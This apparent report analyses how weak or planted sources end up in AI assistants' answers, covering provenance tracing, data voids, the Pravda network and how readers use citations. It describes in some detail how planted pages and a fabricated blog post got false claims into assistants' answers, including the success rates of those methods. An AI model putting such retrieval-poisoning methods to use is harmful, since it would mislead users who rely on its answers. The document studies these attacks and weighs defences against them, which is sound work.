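Signatures are attached to files, but a reader usually wants to know where a claim began, and the same claim can pass through ten documents that have no sentence in common. Forethought's *Design Sketches*, which also contains the reliability tracker, proposes "provenance tracing" to address this. Software would split documents into separate claims, follow the citations behind each claim, and arrange them in a tree. It would pass trust along the branches and detect circular citation.

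Suppose five pages report that the southern districts' water is safe. One is the local paper, which cites a neighbourhood site. That site cites "press reports", with a link back to the paper. Two other pages cite the paper, and the last cites one of those two. An assistant might tell a reader that five outlets agree. Software that follows the links and records which pages it has visited will return to the paper without finding a laboratory result. If trust can start only at original evidence, as it starts at approved seeds in TrustRank, none of the five pages receives any.

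The tree could also show where a claim changed. If the company's notice has the word "northern" and the paper's report of it doesn't, comparing the two shows where the word was dropped. This requires only the documents, provided that they name their sources. The statistical methods that detect copying from shared mistakes need a long record of each source, and they can't find where a single claim changed.

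Many articles don't identify their sources. A reporter may write "officials said", or copy a rival without credit, and the software would then have to guess the origin from wording and dates. It must also judge whether each cited document supports the claim. Automatic judges are unreliable at this even for single citations, and their errors compound along a chain. In the test by Goo and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted 46% of the supported claims. If its errors were independent, it would accept all four links in a sound four-link chain only 4% of the time. Newer models probably do better.

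Signatures would help by establishing what each document contained. A newspaper can change a page after others have cited it, and a tracer that checks the page later retrieves only the new version. A signed copy shows which version the citing writer could have read.

A more ambitious proposal, the "full epistemic stack", would extend this tracing to cover everything from raw observations to the conclusions people draw from them. For the water notice, the chain would continue past the company to the laboratory's measurements and the samples behind them. Laboratories would have to publish these records in a form that programs can follow, and neither an assistant nor a newspaper can make that happen alone.

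### Signing the assistant's own answer

The assistant's answer is a document too, and the company that runs the assistant could sign a record of how it came about. A useful record would contain:

- the question, the answer and the time
- the exact version of the model and its instructions
- the searches it ran and a hash of every page it opened
- the passages it placed before the model, and which of them the answer cites

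At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 20 pages take up just 640 bytes. But a hash can only confirm a copy that somebody has kept, so the company or an archive would also have to store the pages.

With such a record, the resident who drank the water could prove what the assistant had answered, and the company couldn't later dispute it. A checker could compare each citation with the page as it stood that day. The record would also help test citation faithfulness, because a page that the assistant opened only after writing its answer can't have influenced that answer. It wouldn't prove that the model used a page opened earlier, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Testing that requires rerunning the model without the page, and the record would contain everything needed except the model itself, which the company may have retired.

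A signature alone can't stop a company from deleting embarrassing records. The company could also post a hash of each record immediately to a public log that nobody can quietly edit, so that a missing record leaves a gap. The questions can stay private, but people could guess a short one and compare its hash, so the software should mix in a long random number before hashing. The company could still sign a false record that lists pages the model never saw. Detecting that would take an outside auditor, or secure hardware that signs only what the program did, similar to the protected chips that Young and colleagues recommend for cameras.

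Software developers already publish records of this kind. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, displays one for Encypher's text-signing library. The record lists the hash of the finished file, the exact version of the source code, the automated process that built the file, and its entry number in a public log. Anyone who downloads the library can check that it came from that code. An answer record would need the same elements, with web pages in place of source code. However, a language model may give a different answer each time, whereas a developer can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the results.

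The Content Credentials in AI-generated media are a more limited example. They can identify the tool that made a file, but someone reading an assistant's answer already knows which tool wrote it. A record of the pages the answer drew on would be more useful.

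## How weak sources end up in confident answers

A signed record can show which page misled an assistant, but only afterwards, when the resident may already have drunk the water. Source laundering, in which a weak claim loses its warning signs before it reaches the reader, has to be stopped earlier.

Suppose people in the southern districts should still be boiling their water, and somebody on a neighbourhood forum writes that it's "probably fine everywhere by now". That guess can become a fact in six steps:

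| Step | What happens to the forum post | Defence that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | Somebody posts a guess | Moderators remove it |
| 2. Lack of competition | Few other pages mention the southern districts, or several sites copy the post | Reliable publishers cover the question |
| 3. Retrieval | The search returns the post | The assistant filters sites by rating, or declines to answer |
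| 4. Summary | "Probably" and the forum's name disappear | The assistant names the source in the sentence |
| 5. Mixing | The claim stands beside facts from the water company | The assistant demands independent confirmation of each claim |
| 6. Onward citation | A blog repeats the answer, and another assistant finds the blog | Software traces the claim to its origin |

When an assistant mixes a guess with information from the water company, the guess seems somewhat more credible. Once another page cites the guess, the next assistant finds it on two pages instead of one. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repetition alone made models prefer a social media account to a government office.

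All of this can happen without anyone intending it. People who do intend it have the most to gain at the second step, because an assistant can't compare a page with others if it is the only one on its subject.

### When only one page has an answer

A data void is a question on which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes on it dominates the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described the problem for ordinary search engines in 2019. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) adopts their five categories. Voids appear in the first hours after a big event, around newly coined terms, and around old terms that serious writers no longer use. They also appear where two camps use different words for the same thing, and around questions so loaded that reputable sites don't address them.

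Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how little it can take to get a false claim into AI answers. Germain published a page on a personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place after an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The OECD lists the episode in a database of AI incidents as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026).

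The stunt worked partly because nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. That also limits what the stunt proves, since a false answer can't mislead many people if nobody asks the question. The follow-up is more worrying. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published a rival page claiming the title, and the assistant still named Germain. Germain's best guess is that the BBC's own article about the hoax, along with some blog posts, had strengthened the original claim, which would mean that an article debunking the claim counted as support for it.

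In a larger test, Guerra and colleagues constructed 56 data voids in five subject areas, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The assistants used or cited the planted page in 31% of answers. They used the content and cited the page in 28.6% of answers, used the content without a link in 1.0%, and listed the link without using the content in 1.4%. Only 26.8% of the content they used or cited came with a warning, so roughly 22% of all answers passed on a planted claim without one.

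The figure rose from 31% to 42.3% for pages on the more visible websites. This could be because pages on the least visible sites, which waited for search engines to discover them, never made it into answers. If so, the search index does provide some defence, though a weak one.

Sceptical questions helped only slightly, and the choice of assistant had no large effect, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one. The questions contained the planted terms because, in the scenario, somebody has already urged the user to look them up. The 31% therefore applies only to people who ask about a planted subject, which most users never will.

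Voids also seem to explain when ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia run by Elon Musk's xAI. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the Guardian in which the model cited it on the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. According to The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*, the model did not cite Grokipedia on famous controversies such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, where it had plenty of other pages to use. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. The tests covered only a handful of questions, so they illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

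### Pages built to be cited

Most people who want to influence an assistant's answers are selling something. Marketers call the practice generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT, when asked about the best product of some kind, drew in about 44% of cases on a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Germain also found health answers that relied on a fake study a company had posted online about its own medical product. In an assistant's answer, such self-promotion can read like an independent recommendation.

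Some of this optimisation improves a page. A page with references is usually more useful than one without, and Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding references raised a fifth-ranked page's presence in AI answers by up to 115%. But references are easy to imitate, and an assistant that gives a page credit for having them, without opening them, rewards the appearance of care. Goldman warned novices about the same problem with experts who have a smooth manner.

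### Pages written by machines

Language models have made it easy to fill thousands of voids. *Synthetic Sources?* measured how much machine-written text already reaches assistants' answers. For the study, Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their software could read 19,154 of the 26,266 pages the assistants cited. Pangram, a commercial detector, judged 3,056 of the readable pages, or 16%, to be machine-written.

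Copilot had the highest share, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. ChatGPT's 7.3%, for example, is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the software couldn't read. If ChatGPT's pages were readable at the average rate, its share would be about 10%.

How far can anyone trust the detector? It made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022, and it caught all 200 texts that the team had generated with newer models. It did worse on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had exposed as AI content mills, where it passed 31.4% as human. If it missed as many among the cited pages, the true share would be

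$$\frac{0.16}{1-0.314} \approx 0.23$$

In the other direction, a clean record on 200 human texts is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, which would bring the true share down to just under 15%. So somewhere between 15% and 23% is a fair reading. (Nobody confirmed that all 105 articles really were machine-written. The detector may also flag people who wrote a text themselves and used AI to tidy the grammar.)

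None of this shows how often the pages were false. The audit didn't check the flagged pages for accuracy, and they included some from the US government's archive of medical papers and from a United Nations site. A water company could use a model to draft a correct notice from its laboratory results, and the wrong guess on the forum came from a person.

Machine authorship matters more because it can make agreement between sources weaker evidence. One of the sites with the most flagged pages was Factually, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool". An assistant that cites Factually is relaying another AI system's reading of the web, so a reader who counts it as a second source may be counting the same pages twice. Readers also can't easily tell when AI helped write a page. The team checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement saying so and found none.

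The pages flagged as machine-written were mostly on obscure sites. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Of the websites cited, 59% appeared just once, and professional raters have probably rated few of those.

### The Pravda network

Governments can afford to publish at this scale deliberately. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that began in April 2022 and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network's administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

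Hardly anybody reads the network's sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably intended for machines, and used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with a narrative so that language models absorb it.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten assistants on 15 false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as one who assumed the claim was true, and as a "malign" user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it, and 18.22% did neither.

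Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate, with 21 of 416 answers (5%) supporting a false claim. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running four sessions of each assistant in Manchester and four in Bern.

Much of the gap comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately sought misinformation, and its total combines all three prompt styles. The scoring also differed. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard lumped flagged claims in with repeated ones, which is partly right. NewsGuard counted debunkings separately, but it scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a word of caution. By late April,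 the companies had also had some weeks to respond to the publicity, and news coverage of the audit had put corrections online.

The two studies found more similar rates of linking to the network than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard found links to Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 34 of 416 (8%). The 8% is an average across products that differed widely. Copilot linked to the network in 28 of its 104 answers (27%), Grok in six, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none.

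Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain these links better than grooming does. Three of their questions were about broad, widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to them linked to Pravda. All 34 links came from narrow questions about stories that hardly anyone else had covered. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to the broad questions too.

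That reasoning doesn't rule out grooming, since publishing many pages might work only where nothing contradicts them. But NewsGuard's audit, published that March, also points to search. One assistant cited a Pravda story dated 20 February 2025. A model could hardly have learned a story that recent in training, so the assistant must have found it on the web. Neither study tested whether the network has changed the answers models give without searching. That would require asking the same questions with web search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the network grew.

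Neither explanation accounts for the false answers that didn't link to Pravda. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. In NewsGuard's, at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a false claim contained no Pravda link (two of the ten assistants don't cite sources). Some of these claims may have come from other sites that carried the same story. In other cases, the assistant may have accepted a false premise in the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a Stanford audit of news answers that found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". Guerra and colleagues found that a sceptical or excited tone mattered little, but a false premise may have a different effect.

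The dispute is partly about two separate things, the network's purpose and its effect. The network may well be intended to reach AI systems, but its pages get into answers mainly where there is a void. Guerra and colleagues showed that a single page can be enough there, so most of the 3.6 million articles probably have no effect on answers. A network that translates everything into every language will still fill some voids, even if nobody targets them.

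Both sides have reasons for their emphasis. NewsGuard released its audit alongside a new service to protect AI companies from such operations, so it stood to gain from alarm. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that overstating this influence helps the campaigns. They also call their study preliminary, with few questions and a narrow subject.

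### Assistants compared with search engines

Those studies measured assistants' errors without comparing them to other ways of looking something up. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard's help, compared six chatbots with four search engines. The testers took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions on each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put these 30 questions to the chatbots and search engines in July 2026.

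NPR gave a chatbot's answer full marks if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*, gives the counts:

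| | Results collected | Failed to challenge the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (6.7%) |
| Four search engines | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above search results | 62 | A higher rate than the search pages |

The six chatbots debunked the story outright about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Besides the 12 failures, the remaining answers, roughly 33, were muddled.

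The search engines did worse even though their test was easier. A page with nine misleading links and one good one passed, although a reader might never click the good one. But one of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which most English speakers wouldn't use. If Yandex had produced 10 of the 18 failures (an invented figure), the other three engines would have failed 8 times out of 90, or 9%, not far from the chatbots. The results also rest on only 15 narratives, so they are less certain than 300 answers and pages would suggest.

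Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage must come mostly from how they used the pages they found. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had also found a conspiracy theory's only existing debunking, which was in Turkish.

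Bad sources still did some harm. Claude's answers contained state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

The AI summaries varied widely. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story. Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually didn't debunk it, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR doesn't explain the difference. A summary may have less room to examine its sources, or a cheaper model may write it. Because summaries appear automatically, the weakest of these products reaches people who never chose to consult an assistant.

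Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The first point is fair and also applies to the Pravda audits, so none of these numbers measures how much propaganda an ordinary user sees.

### What each defence costs

The earliest defence is to fill the void with reliable information. Abu-Fadel summarises research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. However, fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories, which may have been easier to reject anyway. Fact-checkers also have to spend time on a claim before anyone asks about it, and they will check claims about NATO in Ukraine long before claims about one town's water.

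Filtering sources by rating takes less work. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100, so an assistant with the ratings could drop its pages automatically. NewsGuard expects this to be insufficient, because the network keeps adding new web addresses and its claims also appear on the sites it copies from. Impostor sites are another problem. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that assistants sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes.

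A stricter filter would admit only approved sites. In the audit of machine-written pages, an assistant that cited only the 25 most popular websites would have avoided 97% of those pages but lost 76% of its citations. Most of the lost pages would have been human work, perhaps including reports from the one local paper that had covered the southern districts. Such a filter also creates new voids by removing the small sites that cover what nobody else does. The shortage of sources is worse where reliable outlets block AI companies' crawlers.

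An assistant can also decline to answer when it finds only weak pages. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) shows that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of news prompts that assistants declined fell from 31% to zero, while the share on which they repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The share they answered correctly must also have risen, from 51% to 65%, though NewsGuard presents the overall change as a decline. Per 100 prompts, users got 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones. The old caution was better only if the harm from a false answer is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a correct one. That is surely true for questions about drinking water, but perhaps not for questions about a celebrity's birthday.

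A refusal for lack of evidence can also look like political censorship. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that seven Chinese assistants failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because they refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. It would help if the assistant gave its reason for refusing, for instance that it had found only one page on the subject and couldn't tell who wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could detect voids, as some already do inconsistently, and pass a warning on to the assistant. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, but this fixes only those questions.

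Requiring independent confirmation protects against planted pages if the assistant can recognise copies, but it is hardest on small sources that are right. In an invented example, 1,000 claims appear on small local sites, and 800 of them are true. A second, independent source exists for 30% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. An assistant that requires two sources will relay 240 true claims and 10 false ones, which raises the share of relayed claims that are true from 80% to 96%. It will also withhold 560 true claims to stop 190 false ones. Any rule of this kind does the most harm where few people are reporting. The resident who first notices brown water has no second source, and neither did the Turkish debunking that Caulfield's chatbot found.

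A gentler remedy is to have the assistant try the question again. Caulfield finds that asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question, with attention to the evidence and the sources, usually produces a better answer. An assistant could do this without being asked, though it would reply more slowly. So far, the only evidence for this remedy is one expert's experience.

An assistant that names a weak source in its answer can pass on the claim without suppressing anything and let the reader judge it. But the name helps only readers who recognise it. In NewsGuard's audit, one assistant answered that, according to "an article on Pravda EN", Ukrainian soldiers had reportedly burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The assistant named its source correctly, but a reader who had never heard of Pravda EN would have learned only that some publication had reported the story. The assistant needed to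 add that the site republishes Russian state media.

The warning also has to come early. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such story. Meta AI's answer did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph. For the resident with the boil notice, a better answer would state in its first sentence that the company still tells the southern districts to boil their water, and in its second that the only page contradicting this is an anonymous forum post.

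## What readers do with citations and labels

A citation protects only the readers who open it, unless one of them reports an error. The resident of the southern districts could discover the missing word "northern" by opening the water company's notice, but records of real browsing suggest that few people would.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

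The 1% is approximate because the researchers counted at most three links per summary and collected the search pages in April, by which time some summaries had probably changed. Many searches don't need checking.

Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, and these searches might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After they accounted for the wording of each query and people's habits, the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained.

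Agarwal and Sen (2026) have since tested the cause directly in a field experiment, using a browser extension that removed Google's summaries for a random subset of participants. They report in the online publication ProMarket that when a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid links to other sites fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. The sample was 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

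Not all of those lost clicks were attempts to check information, because without a summary people often have to open a page to get any answer. The 1% is therefore the better guide to how often readers follow a citation, although some may check a summary against an ordinary result instead.

People check more in experiments, where researchers pay them and often give them hard questions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave each of 308 people four tasks with linked sources. Participants clicked a source in 26% of these tasks, but 189 never clicked one.

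### Trust in unopened citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The links came from a Google search for pages matching the finished answer, but some participants instead got random links from other people's questions.

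Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

The paper's best-known claim is that even random citations raise trust, but its own regression supports this only weakly. Relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 less, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which could be chance. Participants saw only a number such as [1] until they moved the mouse over it, which they did for just 10% of the answers with citations. Otherwise, they couldn't have known whether a link was random. The gap between random and relevant links is too large for those few checks to explain, so it may come from chance differences between the groups. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are. Combined, the two kinds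 of citation added about 0.4 points, mostly for links that nobody had inspected.

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust. Participants who had looked at a random link didn't trust the chatbot's next answers any less.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence about bad references, from a larger experiment. Li and Aral showed 4,927 people, representative of American adults, Google's AI summaries on nine questions, from gun control to vaccine schedules. References increased both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, with no detectable difference between valid links and broken or invented ones. Trust clearly rose on only three of the nine questions, including one on inflation policy.

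Users' choices between whole answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* is a public website where a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models with web search, and votes for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from the spring of 2025. They used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning such votes into scores:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

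Here s_A and s_B are the overall scores of the two models, x is how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, on a normalised scale, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, β was 0.21.

The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. The coefficient (β) was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two otherwise equal models, the one with an extra unit of either kind wins about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect.

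These are correlations, and answers with more citations may also be better in other ways. Some "irrelevant" citations pointed to a page on a related subject, or to a source that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. Even so, a company that trained a model to win such votes would reward it almost as much for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one.

### Labels that raise trust in an outlet

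Provenance labels, which show the signed record of where a file came from, also affect trust. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each person saw six article previews with photographs, three from a widely trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one. The pairs were CBS News and HuffPost in the US, the BBC and The Sun in the UK, and NRK and ABC Nyheter in Norway.

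Some previews had no label. Others had only a Content Credentials logo, or the logo with the photograph's source, date and place, or a full panel that also described how the outlet had verified and edited it. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales. These are the gains over no label:

| Label | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Source details | +0.29 | +0.54 |
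| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 |

The logo alone did not raise trust in the American outlets. By the paper's estimates, the full panel raised trust by about 0.67 points for the less trusted outlets and 0.51 points for the others, which slightly narrowed the gap of roughly one point between them.

Whether this is good for readers depends on which outlets use the labels. If 90% of reliable outlets and 30% of unreliable ones label their photographs, a label should triple a reader's odds that an outlet is reliable. If both kinds use labels equally often, a label shouldn't change those odds, and any extra trust is a mistake. The experiment can't show whether readers would notice the difference, because it included no AI-generated images. Trattner and colleagues also had to make up some label details because the real ones weren't public, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. Participants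 had no way to check those details, so the gains show how people respond to a detailed label, accurate or not.

An earlier experiment, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), used social media posts. According to Trattner and colleagues, its labels helped people detect manipulated content but lowered their trust in credible sources.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed disclosures of how a newsroom used AI led readers to check sources more but reduced their trust and their subscriptions, even though the same readers said they preferred detail. A publisher that encourages readers to check sources in this way may therefore lose money.

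### When a few checkers are enough

Not every reader needs to check an assistant's citations. Most people never test the brakes of a new car, because they rely on inspectors and on other drivers' complaints. Readers could rely on each other in the same way if their complaints about an assistant reach somebody who acts on them.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question and the assistant has the answer wrong. One reader in 100 opens the citation, half of those notice the error, and a fifth of those who notice report it. On average, the number of people who see the wrong answer before anyone reports it is

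$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.2} = 1000$$

If the company corrects the error at once, the other 9,000 people get the right answer. If the correction takes a day and 2,000 people ask in that time, 7,000 get the right answer. If there is no way to report the error, it misleads about 9,950 people, everyone except the 50 or so who noticed it.

Relying on readers to report errors works badly for rare questions. If only 50 people in a town ask about the southern districts, the chance that any of them reports the error is about 5%. It also works less well for assistants than for newspapers, which print one text for everybody, because an assistant may write a new answer each time. Correcting one conversation doesn't help the next reader, so the company has to find and fix the cause, such as an outdated page or a snippet without the word "northern".

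False reports are also a risk, as in any system that relies on users' ratings. Complaints about citations are easier to check than most, since an employee only has to compare the sentence with the cited page. The company could also notify people who had already received the wrong answer, which a newspaper can rarely do for its readers.

### Which displays help readers tell right from wrong

A citation or label can raise trust in every answer, lower it in every answer, or help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Only experiments that include both right and wrong answers can measure the last effect.

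Kim and colleagues used 12 difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without three links, and then gave their own answer. The table shows how often they agreed with Theta.

| Display | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Difference |
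|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

People often agreed with the wrong answers because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links improved people's judgement by raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones.

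Which display is better depends on how accurate the assistant is. These figures imply that if Theta were right half the time, people would reach the right answer 52.6% of the time with links alone and 51.5% with both. If Theta were right 90% of the time, they would do better with both (74.2%) than with links alone (69.2%), because agreeing with a mostly accurate assistant is usually correct.

The benefit also depended on good links. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. 45 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta for that reason. Readers would lose much of this protection if an assistant looked for pages to fit an answer it already had. People who clicked were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had links and didn't click, but they took about twice as long. Clicking may not have caused the higher accuracy,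 since more careful people may be more likely to click.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanations visibly contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations had such contradictions, including one whose population figures put only about half of South Americans in Brazil. The contradictions arose by chance and on different questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

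People look at source text more when it appears beside the claim. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) studied 394 people who used an AI search tool to research a political or scientific controversy and write a short essay. Cards showed each source's title, site and a snippet. People moved the mouse over the cards 24 times on average when they were in a sidebar next to the text, compared with four times when they were in a collapsed list. With either design, people clicked through to the sources less than once per session on average. The sidebar also made people agree more with the claims under debate, which means it persuaded them but did not necessarily improve their judgement. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) was a later experiment with 372 people. As the number of citations grew, sidebar users' essays scored higher for critical thinking than other users' did. Software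 assigned those scores, and neither experiment tested whether people could spot false claims.

In their experiment, Li and Aral coloured passages of an assistant's output orange where the model had low confidence and green where it had high confidence. Trust fell when people saw only orange, and fell less when they saw both colours. Li and Aral conclude that disclosing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but they didn't test green alone, so the effect of showing only high confidence remains unknown. Lower trust would be an improvement if people mainly lost trust in false passages, but the experiment didn't measure this.

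None of these experiments put a professional rating of the source beside an assistant's answer. Li and Aral came closest by showing the percentage of users who had found an answer helpful. High percentages produced more trust than low ones, even though the researchers had chosen them at random. A NewsGuard score might influence readers just as easily, but it would help them only to the extent that it predicts which claims are right.

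General warnings seem to have less effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. A warning about this bias changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

These experiments also did not test naming the source in the sentence itself. The argument for doing so comes from the click data, since readers who never open a link would still see a name in the text. But the name could also distract them from the content. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers of unlabelled news comments were slightly less confident about fallacious comments than about sound ones (3.79 against 3.90). When a label identified the author as a human, an AI or a mixture of the two, that gap was no longer significant. The difference between the labelled and unlabelled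 groups was not significant either, so this is only a hint that names might distract readers. A proper test would attach well-known and obscure names to both true and false claims, and count how often readers believed each.

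## Who pays the assistant and who pays the source

Few readers open the citations, so most rely on the company behind the assistant to keep its answers accurate. The company's incentive to do so depends partly on who pays it. Users may pay for a subscription, advertisers for space beside the answers, and shops or airlines a commission on sales. A company may also offer the assistant free and cover the cost from another business, such as web search. Most large companies combine several of these.

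### Why a seller stays honest

Nobody can inspect next month's answers before paying for them, and a court is unlikely to enforce a promise that they will be balanced. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that repeat sales can do the work of a court. A seller that cheats makes an extra profit now but loses the future custom of buyers who find out. Let p be the chance that a buyer notices, V the value today of the profit on that buyer's future custom, and g the gain from cheating. Honesty pays as long as

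$$pV > g$$

Suppose a company makes $8 a month on each subscriber after costs. It values each month's profit at 95% of the previous month's, mostly because some subscribers will leave anyway. Then

$$V = 8\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3 + \dots) = 8 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 152$$

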